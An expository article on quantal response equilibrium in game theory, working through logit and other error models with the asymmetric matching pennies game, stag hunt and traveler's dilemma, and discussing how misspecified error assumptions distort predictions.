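# Quantal response equilibrium: how it models error-prone play, and what happens when the errors are misdescribed

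## Games, best responses and random choice

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a game theory model of players who make errors. Each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones and correctly allows for the errors of the others. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the model in 1995, and researchers have since used it mainly to explain laboratory experiments on situations such as auctions, bargaining, voting and market entry. Its predictions depend on assumptions about the errors, but researchers can observe only the choices, not the errors themselves.

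A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function πᵢ for each player i, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions, so player i chooses action sᵢ with probability σᵢ(sᵢ). If the players choose independently, the combination s = (s₁, …, sₙ) occurs with probability p(s) = σ₁(s₁) × … × σₙ(sₙ), and player i's expected payoff is the sum of p(s)πᵢ(s) over all combinations.

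A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. A player who mixes between two actions in a Nash equilibrium must therefore expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise the player could do better by dropping the worse one.

### A game of matching pennies

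The running example is a game from experiments that the economist Jack Ochs published in 1995. One player picks a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row prefers the outcomes Up-Left and Down-Right, and Column prefers the other two. No pair of definite actions is stable, because one player always gains by switching, so any Nash equilibrium must be mixed.

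Let p be the probability that row plays Up and q the probability that column plays Left. Row's expected payoff is 4q from Up and 1 − q from Down, so row is indifferent when q = 1/5. Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so column is indifferent when p = 1/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, row plays Up half the time and column plays Left one time in five.

Oddly, each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If we replace the 4 with any positive number x, row's indifference condition becomes xq = 1 − q, so q = 1/(1 + x). Column's condition does not contain x, so p stays at 1/2. Raising row's payoff from Up-Left from 1 to 4 therefore cuts column's probability of playing Left from 1/2 to 1/5 but does not change how often row plays Up. Row's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but Up is still no better for row than Down because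 column plays Left less often.

People do not play this way. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) gives the frequencies from Ochs's experiment by block of periods. Row players chose Up 52.7% of the time in the first 16 periods, 57.3% in the next 16 and 61.0% in the 16 after that. Column players chose Left 36.6%, 39.3% and 30.2% of the time, well above the predicted 20%. In the last four periods the share of Up fell to 45.5%, though four periods are a small sample. Economists call the tendency to favor the action with one's own large prize the own-payoff effect, and later experiments with games of the same structure found it too.

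These row players were not best responding either. Against a column player who chooses Left 36.6% of the time, Up is worth 1.46 and Down only 0.63, so a perfect maximizer would always play Up. The row players chose Up barely more than half the time, which is roughly what one would expect of people who respond to payoffs but make some errors.

### Random utility

Psychologists modelled such behaviour long before game theorists did. When subjects in perception experiments judge which of two lights is brighter, they seldom err if the difference is large, but their answers approach 50–50 as the difference shrinks to zero. L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 built models of choice on this pattern. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities of all the options. If expected payoffs replace intensities, a player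 choosing between two actions with expected payoffs of 3 and 1 picks the first three times in four.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that this rule is awkward for games. It makes no sense for negative payoffs. Its choice probabilities also change when a constant is added to every payoff, which should make no strategic difference. Adding 10 to both payoffs in the example lowers the probability of the better action from 75% to 54%.

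Random utility is a more general approach. A person attaches to each action its payoff plus a random term, and picks the action with the highest total. With two actions worth π₁ and π₂, the person chooses the first when

π₁ + με₁ > π₂ + με₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the random terms and μ sets their size. Rearranged, the condition is that (π₁ − π₂)/μ exceeds ε₂ − ε₁. So the probability of choosing the first action is F((π₁ − π₂)/μ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two random terms. Only payoff differences matter now, and a constant added to both payoffs drops out. If neither random term is more likely than the other to be the larger, F(0) = 1/2 and the better action is the more likely choice.

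The shape of F comes from the error structure, meaning the joint distribution one assumes for the random terms. If their difference is uniform around zero, the choice probability rises in a straight line with the payoff difference until it reaches one. If the terms are independent and each follows the Gumbel (type-I extreme-value) distribution, the result is the logit formula. The probability of action j is then

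exp(λπⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions and λ = 1/μ is the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the probability piles up on the best action. For a payoff difference of 5, a precision of 0.2 gives the better action 73% of the choices, and a precision of 2 gives it more than 99.99%.

In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden developed this into a practical method for economists to study choices from a short list, such as whether to travel to work by car, bus or train. His survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) covers Luce's model. "Quantal" describes choices that come in separate units, and game theorists later adopted the word.

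### From trembles to payoff-sensitive errors

Game theorists had used errors before, but to choose among the equilibria of flawless players rather than to describe flawed ones. Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of them implausible, and in 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed keeping only those that survive a small chance that each player "trembles" and selects an unintended action. In the simplest version, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on payoffs, so a player with a 5% tremble is as likely to make a mistake that loses a thousand dollars as one that loses a cent. Roger Myerson's 1978 refinement made mistakes that lose more less likely. But as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) observe in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, both definitions concern what happens as the errors become negligible.

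One can keep the trembles at a fixed size and fit them to data. McKelvey and Palfrey did something like this in 1992 with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to seize the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. In every Nash equilibrium the first player seizes the larger share at once, but fewer than one in ten first players did so. McKelvey and Palfrey modeled errors as unrelated to payoffs.

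In the matching pennies game, errors that ignore payoffs would not resolve the own-payoff puzzle, because they leave the Nash prediction unchanged unless they are frequent. Suppose that each player chooses at random with probability t and otherwise does what is best, and that both know this. Row's total probability of playing Up must still be 1/2 to make column indifferent, and column's total probability of playing Left must still be 1/5 to make row indifferent. The players adjust their deliberate choices to offset the random ones, which they can do as long as t is no more than 0.4.

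The argument fails when errors are sensitive to payoffs. A row player who follows the logit rule plays Up more than half the time only if Up has the higher expected payoff, and an indifferent row player plays each action equally often. If the prize for Up-Left rises while column's behaviour stays fixed, row plays Up more. Column then moves away from Left, which reverses some of the increase but not all of it, because column would have no reason to move if row's frequency of Up had returned to its old level.

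The idea that random payoffs could generate random play goes back to John Harsanyi, who in 1973 addressed a worry about mixed strategies. In a mixed Nash equilibrium a player is indifferent, and so has no reason to use the prescribed probabilities. Harsanyi added to each payoff a small random fluctuation that only the player receiving that payoff can see. Row then almost always has a strict preference, for Up when the fluctuation favours Up and for Down otherwise. Column can't see the fluctuation, so Row appears to randomize. As the fluctuations shrink to zero, the frequencies of play approach those of the original mixed equilibrium.

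Harsanyi's fluctuations vanish in the limit. Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, dropped the requirement that players use only best responses. He instead required that the probability of playing a strategy never fall as its expected payoff rises. Later writers adopted the version in which the probabilities increase linearly with expected payoffs, which corresponds to the uniform case above.

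In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied econometricians' existing statistical models of discrete choice to games. They did not require the random terms to be vanishingly small, but they did require the choice probabilities to be consistent with the expected payoffs they produce (a fixed point). They proved that such an equilibrium exists. For the logit case, they showed that the equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the errors go to zero, and that in almost all games this process selects a single Nash equilibrium. They also fitted the model to data from several experiments, including Ochs's.

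### Mistakes or private tastes

There are two accounts of what the random terms stand for, and the mathematics is the same under both.

One account attributes the randomness in choice to mistakes, as when a player misperceives a payoff, miscalculates or loses concentration. This is close to the psychologists' view that choice is itself random, so the same person may well choose differently when facing the same problem twice. The other account comes from McFadden, who treated individual choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, 2000). For example, a commuter who takes the slower bus may dislike parking or enjoy the walk. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he started from a population with varied tastes, in which the costs of two alternatives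 set a tipping point between the people who choose each one. The probability of choosing an alternative is then the share of the population on its side of that point.

In a game, the second account, which treats the random terms as unobserved tastes, also requires that opponents know as little about a player's tastes as the analyst does. This is Harsanyi's setting, except that the fluctuations do not shrink. The random terms might then reflect differences in risk aversion, envy or altruism. Goeree and colleagues consider this interpretation the more common one in economic applications.

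Choice frequencies from a single game are not enough to distinguish mistakes from private tastes. A row player in Ochs's game who chose Down by mistake lost money and would presumably welcome correction, while one who chose it out of a private liking for it made no mistake. The two explanations can also lead to different expectations about repeated play. Someone with a stable taste for Down should keep choosing it while conditions stay the same, whereas fresh mistakes would scatter across periods. An analyst who assumes new and independent random terms in every period therefore rules out stable tastes as the source of the randomness, even without saying so.

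### When the model is wrong

A statistical model is a family of possible processes, one for each value of its parameters. The logit model of a single choice, for instance, contains one process for each λ. A model is misspecified if no parameter value gives the process that produced the data. Maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, still gives an estimate in that case. It selects the parameter value under which the observed data would have been most probable, and as the data accumulate it generally converges to the member of the family closest to the true process. The estimate becomes more and more stable, so it is easy to mistake for an accurate one.

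Suppose that half of a population chooses at random and the other half always takes the better of two actions. Then 75% of choices go to the better action, however large the payoff difference. An analyst who sees only choices with a payoff difference of 1, and who assumes that everyone shares one precision, will estimate λ at about 1.1 and fit the data perfectly. For a payoff difference of 3, that estimate predicts 96%, but the true figure is still 75%. Pooling equal numbers of choices from both situations lowers the estimate to about 0.45, which predicts 61% and 80%. Both predictions are wrong, and nobody in the population has a precision of 0.45. Assuming a shared precision is common. Golman notes in *Homogeneity Bias* that most experimental treatments yield a single logit parameter for a whole pool of subjects.

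The assumption that the random terms are independent can also fail. It implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take the bus, and the bus company adds a second line identical to the first. Logit then predicts a third for each option, so a sixth of all commuters would switch from driving to taking the bus, even though the new line is the same as the old one. Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's model in 1960. Jerry Hausman and McFadden later devised a test of the assumption. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, the test involves estimating the model once with all the options and once with a subset, then checking whether the estimates differ systematically. If they do, the test shows that the assumption is wrong, but not what should replace it.

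An accurate prediction is weaker evidence for a model than it may seem. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, McFadden's team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would use the bus once BART was running.

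## How choice probabilities become an equilibrium

In a game, unlike in most individual decisions, one player's errors change what the other players' actions are worth. The others then play differently, which changes what the first player's actions are worth. A QRE is a list of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities are an error-prone response to the expected payoffs created by the other players' probabilities.

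### From random terms to a fixed point

Take one player, i, and write π̄ᵢⱼ for the expected payoff of that player's action j. As in the random utility model, the player picks the action with the highest total of payoff and random term, π̄ᵢⱼ + μεᵢⱼ. The probability of choosing action j is the probability that the draws of the random terms put j on top:

Qᵢⱼ(π̄ᵢ) = Pr(π̄ᵢⱼ + μεᵢⱼ ≥ π̄ᵢₖ + μεᵢₖ for every action k).

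Player i's quantal response function, Qᵢ, turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities. Once we have it, we no longer need the random terms.

The expected payoffs depend in turn on how the other players behave. Opponents know the error structure but cannot see player i's draws, so to them player i is simply someone who chooses action j with probability σᵢⱼ. Let σ stand for the probabilities of all the players together. A QRE is a σ that satisfies

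σᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ(π̄ᵢ(σ)) for every player i and every action j.

If we use the equilibrium choice probabilities σ to compute expected payoffs and put those into the quantal response functions Qᵢ, we get σ back, so σ is a fixed point. The players' beliefs about each other are therefore correct, because σ is both what they expect and how they play. Replacing each Qᵢ with a best response gives the definition of Nash equilibrium.

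A small example shows why a fixed point has to exist. Goeree and colleagues discuss a "battle of the sexes" experiment in which each of two players chooses a modest or a greedy action. If they choose differently, the greedy player gets 6 and the modest player gets 2. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. Let p be the probability that each player is modest. The expected payoff is then 2(1 − p) from being modest and 6p from being greedy, a difference of 2 − 8p. A logit player with a precision of 0.4 is modest 69% of the time against an opponent who is never modest, and 8% of the time against one who always is. The player's probability of being modest is therefore above p when p = 0 and below p when p = 1. It changes continuously with p, so it must equal p somewhere in between, which happens at about 0.39. The subjects chose the modest action 37% of the time, compared with 25% in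 the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

Brouwer's theorem extends this argument to any finite number of players and actions. By this theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of all possible σ has all three properties. Expected payoffs change continuously with σ because they are sums of products of probabilities, and the quantal response functions are continuous as long as the random terms have a density. A best response is not continuous, because it jumps from one action to another as soon as the second becomes slightly better. The theorem guarantees at least one QRE, but some games have several.

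### Two routes to the logit formula

Logit is by far the most common quantal response function. The first derivation starts from independent random terms that follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

Suppose that the draw for action j is x. Action j beats action k if the draw for k is below x + λ(π̄ⱼ − π̄ₖ), where λ = 1/μ. The draws are independent, so the probability that j beats every other action is a product of terms, one for each rival:

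exp(−e^(−x) · exp(λ(π̄ₖ − π̄ⱼ))).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The density of the draw x is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), and it supplies the missing term for j itself. If we write A for the sum of exp(λ(π̄ₖ − π̄ⱼ)) over all the actions, including j, the probability of choosing j is

∫ e^(−x) exp(−A e^(−x)) dx.

The substitution t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of e^(−At) from zero to infinity, which is 1/A. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/A by exp(λπ̄ⱼ) gives the logit formula, exp(λπ̄ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λπ̄ₖ).

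The other derivation has no random terms. Suppose that a player chooses a probability distribution over the actions, and that choosing precisely takes effort. Entropy, H = −Σⱼ σⱼ ln σⱼ, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when the player is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, ln J, when all J actions are equally likely. Let the effort, measured in units of payoff, be (ln J − H)/λ, so that uniform play takes none and certainty takes the most. The player maximizes expected payoff minus this effort.

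Moving a little probability from action k to action j gains π̄ⱼ − π̄ₖ per unit of probability and adds a cost of (ln σⱼ − ln σₖ)/λ per unit. At the best distribution these must be equal, so σⱼ/σₖ = exp(λ(π̄ⱼ − π̄ₖ)), which is the logit rule again. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, point out that the choice of entropy as the cost is rather arbitrary. In that respect, entropy is no better founded than the Gumbel distribution.

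Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, prove a related result. If we fix the expected payoff of every action, logit play has the highest entropy of all the ways of playing that have at least as high an overall expected payoff. The precision λ is the amount of entropy players must give up for one more unit of expected payoff. Stating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars therefore divides λ by 100 and leaves play unchanged, so we can't interpret a precision of 2 without knowing the units of the payoffs.

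### A fixed point worked by hand

In the asymmetric matching pennies game, the payoff advantage of Up over Down is 5q − 1 for row, and that of Left over Right is 1 − 2p for column. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an action equals λ times its payoff advantage. A logit QRE is therefore a pair (p, q) that satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(5q − 1) and ln(q/(1 − q)) = λ(1 − 2p).

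One can seldom solve such equations by hand, but Friedman and Mauersberger show that some points on the curve are easy to find. One such point is where both players would lose the same amount by choosing their worse action. Because they share the same λ, they must then choose their better action with equal probability. Row's better action is Up and column's is Right, so equal probabilities give p = 1 − q and equal losses give 5q − 1 = 2p − 1. The solution is p = 5/7 and q = 2/7.

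To check this, we substitute q = 2/7 into row's equation. Up's payoff advantage is 10/7 − 1 = 3/7 and its odds are 5 to 2, so λ must equal (7/3) ln 2.5, or about 2.14. In column's equation, Left's payoff advantage is 1 − 10/7 = −3/7 and its odds are 2 to 5. Since ln(2/5) = −ln 2.5, this gives the same λ, so (5/7, 2/7) is a logit QRE at that precision.

Row plays Up 71% of the time here, compared with 50% in the Nash equilibrium, and column plays Left 29% of the time, compared with 20%. Up is the better action for row, worth 1.14 against 0.71 for Down, but row still plays Down two times in seven. Both players earn more than in the Nash equilibrium. Row gets 1.02 instead of 0.80 because Up-Left, the cell with the large prize, comes up twice as often. Column gets 0.59 instead of 0.50 because row's play is more predictable, so column guesses right more often.

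The two derivations of logit explain row's choice of Down differently. If the random terms are Gumbel, row plays Down when the draws favour it, and the standard deviation of each random term is about 0.60 in payoff units. If precision is costly, row could play Up every time and earn 1.14, but the effort would cost 0.32, leaving 0.82. Playing Up five times in seven costs only 0.04 and leaves 0.98.

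Ochs's subjects deviated from Nash in the same directions, but no single precision reproduces both how often they played Up and how often they played Left. For the third block of periods, dividing the log odds by the payoff advantage gives a precision of about 0.9 for the row players and 3.8 for the column players. In a logit QRE with a common λ, the two numbers must be equal. The column figure is sensitive to small changes in the data because it divides by a payoff advantage of only 0.22, but the row players do look noisier.

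### The logit curve

Each precision has its own QRE, so we can follow the equilibrium as λ rises. In the running example it moves as follows.

| Precision λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 2.14 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.205 |
| Nash limit | 0.500 | 0.200 |

As λ rises from zero, row starts to favour Up first, because Up is much better than Down against an opponent who mixes evenly. Column has almost no reason to favour either action until row does. Column then shifts towards Right, which makes Up less attractive, so row's probability of Up peaks at about 73% and falls back towards one half. The own-payoff effect is therefore largest at moderate values of λ and disappears as λ approaches zero or infinity.

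The curve must end at a Nash equilibrium because, in the limit, players use only best responses. If action k is worse than action j by a fixed amount g, the odds of k against j are exp(−λg), which go to zero as λ grows. Here both actions are still played in the limit because the difference in their payoffs shrinks about as fast as λ grows. At λ = 10, the advantage of Up has fallen to 0.03.

Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit QRE. In a game where both players get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone. But A is never worse than B, so a logit player chooses A at least half the time at any precision, and no sequence of logit QRE can approach that equilibrium.

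Matching pennies games have only one curve, but coordination games can have more. James Bland's *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the stag hunt as an example. Each player either hunts a stag, which pays 4 if the other player also hunts and 0 otherwise, or takes a safe option that pays a fixed amount *a* regardless. When *a* = 3, there are three Nash equilibria: both players hunt, both play safe, or each hunts with probability 3/4.

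Every logit QRE of this game is symmetric, so a single equation describes them all. If each player hunts with probability p, hunting has a payoff advantage of 4p − 3, and therefore

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (4p − 3).

We can find all the equilibria from this formula by checking which values of p give a positive λ. For p below 1/2, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so λ is positive. This part of the curve starts from uniform play at λ = 0, and p falls quickly as λ rises. By λ = 1 the players hunt only 6% of the time, and the probability of hunting approaches zero as λ grows without limit. Between 1/2 and 3/4 the formula gives a negative λ, so there are no equilibria there. Above 3/4, λ is positive again, but it never falls below about 3.59, which it reaches at p of about 0.925. The only QRE for λ below that minimum is the one in which the players mostly play safe, while for λ above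 it there are three. At λ = 4, for instance, the probability of hunting is almost zero, 0.867 or 0.972.

The part of the curve that starts from uniform play is the principal branch. The rest is a separate branch that starts near the mixed Nash equilibrium at very high λ, turns around when λ has fallen to 3.59, and approaches the equilibrium in which both hunt as λ rises again. According to Bland and Turocy, a typical game has an odd number of logit QRE at any λ, and every branch except the principal one connects two Nash equilibria and so has at least one turning point. The principal branch can have turning points too, so programs that trace it let λ fall as well as rise.

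McKelvey and Palfrey select a single Nash equilibrium, the one at the end of the principal branch. In the stag hunt with a = 3, this is the equilibrium in which both players choose safety, although both would earn more if they both hunted. The branch leads there because it starts from random play, against which hunting yields 2 on average and safety yields 3. If a is below 2, hunting is the better reply to random play, and the branch leads to the equilibrium in which both hunt.

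John Harsanyi and Selten had earlier called the less risky equilibrium of such a game risk-dominant. For two-by-two coordination games, Friedman and Mauersberger give conditions on the payoffs under which the path from uniform play can reach only the risk-dominant Nash equilibrium. Their result covers a wide class of error structures, so the selection in those games does not depend on choosing logit. Researchers mostly use the principal branch to fit data as well. Bland and Turocy argue that this is often harmless because many games have no other branch, and because noisy behaviour corresponds to low values of λ, where the other branches may not exist.

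### How a mistake in one response spreads

Because every player responds to the others, an error in the description of one player's response changes the prediction for all of them. Suppose row's true response function gives a probability of Up that is higher by a small amount d than the one an analyst assumes. Let r₁ be the slope of row's response, meaning the change in row's probability of Up per unit change in column's probability of Left, and let r₂ be the slope of column's response to row. Both are slopes at the equilibrium. The changes in play must then satisfy

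Δp = d + r₁Δq and Δq = r₂Δp.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Δp = d / (1 − r₁r₂). With more players or actions, a matrix of slopes replaces the product r₁r₂, and solving for the changes requires inverting the identity matrix minus that matrix.

For logit, the slope is λ times the probability of taking the action, times the probability of not taking it, times the rate at which its payoff advantage changes. At the point (5/7, 2/7), r₁ is about 2.18 and r₂ is about −0.87. Their product is about −1.9, so row's play shifts by d/2.9, about a third of d. If row is three percentage points more inclined to play Up than the analyst thinks, row's equilibrium probability of playing Up rises by only about one point, because column responds by playing Left less often.

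This makes predictions for such games robust, but it also makes mistakes in the model harder to find. A model that misses the row player's observed choice frequency by one percentage point may have that player's response function wrong by three.

The formula compares two equilibria and doesn't describe how players get from one to the other. If the players took turns responding to each other, a disturbance of one point in row's play would become −1.9 points after one round and +3.6 after the next, so play would move away from the equilibrium. For the same reason, guessing probabilities, computing the responses and repeating may not find a QRE, as noted in Bland's chapter.

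In coordination games the players' responses reinforce each other. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If each chooses action A with probability p, the advantage of A is 2p − 1, and uniform play is a QRE at every λ. The slope of each player's response there is λ/2. If both players lean towards A by a small amount d, perhaps because A comes first on the screen, the total change in p is Δp = d + (λ/2)Δp, which gives Δp = d / (1 − λ/2). This is twice the original lean at λ = 1 and ten times at λ = 1.8. The formula is exact only for very small shifts, but a lean of one percentage point at λ = 1.8 still moves play by about nine points.

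The formula divides by zero at λ = 2, where the slope of the response equals one. When λ is above 2, the game has two more equilibria, one on each side of uniform play, and a slight lean toward one action can decide which of them the players reach. The slope also equals one at the turning point in the stag hunt, where an arbitrarily small change in the assumed errors can create or remove a pair of equilibria.

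If the slope exceeds one, the sign reverses. In the stag hunt at λ = 4, the equilibrium at 0.867 has a slope of about 1.8, so anything that makes hunting more attractive to both players lowers the probability of hunting at that equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues find the same reversal in a coordination game about effort, where lowering the cost of effort moves the middle equilibrium towards less effort. They consider such equilibria unstable because play that starts slightly above or below one moves away from it. They treat these equilibria as the boundary between starting points that lead to high effort and those that lead to low effort.

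### The traveler's dilemma

Errors can shift play across almost the whole range of possible actions when each player's errors give the others reason to shift their own actions in the same direction. Kaushik Basu invented a game with this property in 1994. An airline has lost two travelers' suitcases, which held identical antiques, and asks each traveler separately to claim an amount. It pays both travelers the lower of the two claims, then adds a reward of R for the one who claimed less and deducts a penalty of R from the one who claimed more.

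If both players plan to claim the same amount, either can gain by claiming slightly less, because the reward R is larger than the reduction in the claim. This is true at every amount above the minimum, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim the minimum. The equilibrium is the same for any R larger than the smallest possible reduction. Intuitively, though, claiming too much is a much worse mistake when the penalty is large.

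Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, tested this in the laboratory. Holt, a co-author of the study, describes the experiment in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (2005). Subjects claimed between 80 and 200 cents. Each session had about 10 to 12 subjects, randomly paired in each of ten rounds. The penalty was 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 80 cents, depending on the treatment. Each session had a second part with a different penalty, but the following averages come from the first.

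With a penalty of 80 cents, the average claim began at about 120 and fell almost to the Nash level of 80 in the last four rounds. With a penalty of 50 cents, it began somewhat higher and also approached 80. With penalties of 5 and 10 cents, claims began about a dollar above the Nash prediction and then rose slightly. Averages for the two intermediate penalties mostly stayed between 100 and 150. The size of the penalty therefore had the largest effect on behaviour, although it does not change the Nash prediction. With low penalties, subjects moved further from the Nash equilibrium as they gained experience.

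Holt shows how logit errors produce this pattern. Suppose claims must be in steps of ten cents, the penalty and the error parameter μ are both 10 cents, and a player is sure that the other will claim 80. Claiming 80 then earns 80, and every higher claim earns 70, so a logit player is equally likely to make any of the higher claims. The player claims 80 with probability 0.18 and each of the twelve higher amounts with probability 0.07. The average claim is 133.

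If the other player expects this behaviour, a claim of 80 becomes a poor choice. It earns about 88 on average, while a claim of 180 or 190 earns about 124, because the opponent often claims a high amount and the penalty for exceeding a low claim is small. The logit response to these payoffs averages 166. Repeating the calculation a few more times raises the average to 178, where it stops changing. The logit response to this distribution of claims is the same distribution, so it is a logit QRE. Its average is close to what the subjects claimed when the penalty was 10 cents.

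Raising the penalty to 50 cents keeps play near the Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who claims 80, any higher claim loses 50 cents, so errors are rare and do little to make high claims worthwhile. Reducing μ from 10 cents to 1 cent has the same effect, even if the penalty stays at 10 cents.

The close match at 178 is not an independent test, because the value of μ that Holt used is near the 8.3 cents (with a standard error of 0.5) that the researchers estimated from the same experiment. The stronger evidence is that one value of μ produces high claims under a low penalty and low claims under a high one. A later experiment, reported by Goeree and colleagues, provides a better test. Two firms set prices between 60 and 160. Both sell at the lower price, but the firm that set the higher price sells less. The Nash price is 60 regardless of how much less it sells. When the firm with the higher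 price sold a fifth as much as its rival, the average price was about 69. When it sold four-fifths as much, the average was 121. Logit QRE, with the precision already estimated from the 1999 data, predicted 78 and 128. Both predictions are too high, but the difference between them is almost right, and in the less competitive case QRE is much closer to the data than the Nash price is.

In games like these, a player's payoff depends on whether the player's number is higher or lower than the others'. *The Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2002) includes auctions and some coordination and location games in the same class. A small amount of noise can have a large effect in all of these games.

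The noise also has to persist for high claims to last. Holt ran the traveler's dilemma in a class of 20 students, who played in pairs against other pairs with a penalty of 10 cents. Average claims were 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth, when individual claims still ranged from 110 to 200. Holt suggests that if everyone had settled near 150, each pair would have had a clear reason to claim slightly less, and claims might have started to fall. Because claims remained scattered, the pairs could not easily tell what amount to undercut. When Holt raised the penalty to 50 cents, the same students' claims fell to 80 within several rounds.

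Players may make high claims without having reached a fixed point. Holt notes that claims also depend strongly on the penalty when people play the game only once. Such players have had no chance to learn how others behave, so there is little reason to think their beliefs match the actual distribution of claims, as a QRE requires. They may be reasoning only one or two steps ahead, with some allowance for error. In the calculation with a 10-cent penalty, the first two steps raised the average from 80 to 166, most of the way to the equilibrium.

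## How predictions change with the assumed error distribution

Logit is one of several rules under which players choose better actions more often. Researchers also use probit, power and linear rules, and the same game can have a different QRE under each.

### Payoff differences and payoff ratios

The logit, probit and linear rules all assume that players add random terms to their expected payoffs. Probit assumes that these terms are normal. If there are two actions and their terms are independent, each with standard deviation s, a player chooses the better action with probability Φ(Δ/(√2·s)). Here Δ is the difference in expected payoffs, √2·s is the standard deviation of the difference between the terms, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The linear rule assumes that the difference between the terms is uniform from −b to b, so this probability is 1/2 + Δ/(2b), up to a maximum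 of one.

The power rule generalizes Luce's ratio. A player chooses action j with probability πⱼᵃ / Σₖ πₖᵃ, where the exponent a replaces the precision. Wu (2013), in *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets*, derives this rule from logit by replacing each expected payoff with its logarithm. Adding a random term to the logarithm of a payoff amounts to multiplying the payoff by a random factor, so the errors grow in proportion to the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues point out that private random terms added to the payoffs cannot produce Luce's ratio. Such terms make choices depend on payoff differences, whereas the power rule depends on payoff ratios.

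The table shows how often a player picks the better of two actions under each rule. Logit has λ = 1 and the power rule has an exponent of 1. For probit and the linear rule, the difference between the two actions' random terms has the same standard deviation as under logit, about 1.81.

| Rule | Payoffs 1 and 2 | 10 added to both | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Probit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
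| Linear | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Power | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Adding the constant to the payoffs doesn't change the predictions of the three additive rules, but doubling the payoffs does, as *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes for logit. Under the power rule, adding the constant changes the predictions and doubling the payoffs doesn't.

It isn't obvious which kind of rule is right. Under additive rules, adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the predictions, which is reasonable because the constant has no strategic effect. But these rules also predict fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this prediction for logit in two-by-two games and found little support for it.

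The additive rules differ mainly in how they treat large mistakes. When one action is worth 10 more than the other, a player with the errors in the table picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices under logit and once in 57 million under probit. Under the linear rule the player never picks it, so a single such choice in the data would rule out those parameter values. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) uses a rule that can also vary how quickly mistakes become rare as they get larger. The weight on an action is exp(−(βg)ᶜ), where g is the shortfall from the best payoff, and c = 1 gives logit. With β = 1, raising c from 1 to 2 makes a player less careful about a shortfall of 0.5 (choosing the better action 56% of the time instead of 62%) and more careful about a shortfall of 2 (98% instead of 88%). This resembles satisficing, in which people accept anything that is good enough.

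### Matching pennies under other rules

The power rule makes the running example easy to solve. Let P = p/(1 − p) be the odds of Up and Q = q/(1 − q) the odds of Left. Up is then worth 4Q times as much as Down to row, and Left is worth 1/P times as much as Right to column. If both players have the exponent a, then

P = (4Q)ᵃ and Q = P⁻ᵃ.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = 4^(a/(1 + a²)). The expression a/(1 + a²) is zero at a = 0, rises to 1/2 at a = 1, and falls back toward zero as a grows. The odds of Up therefore never exceed 2, so row never plays Up more than two-thirds of the time. At a = 1 the equilibrium is p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. As a grows, the equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium, as it does with logit.

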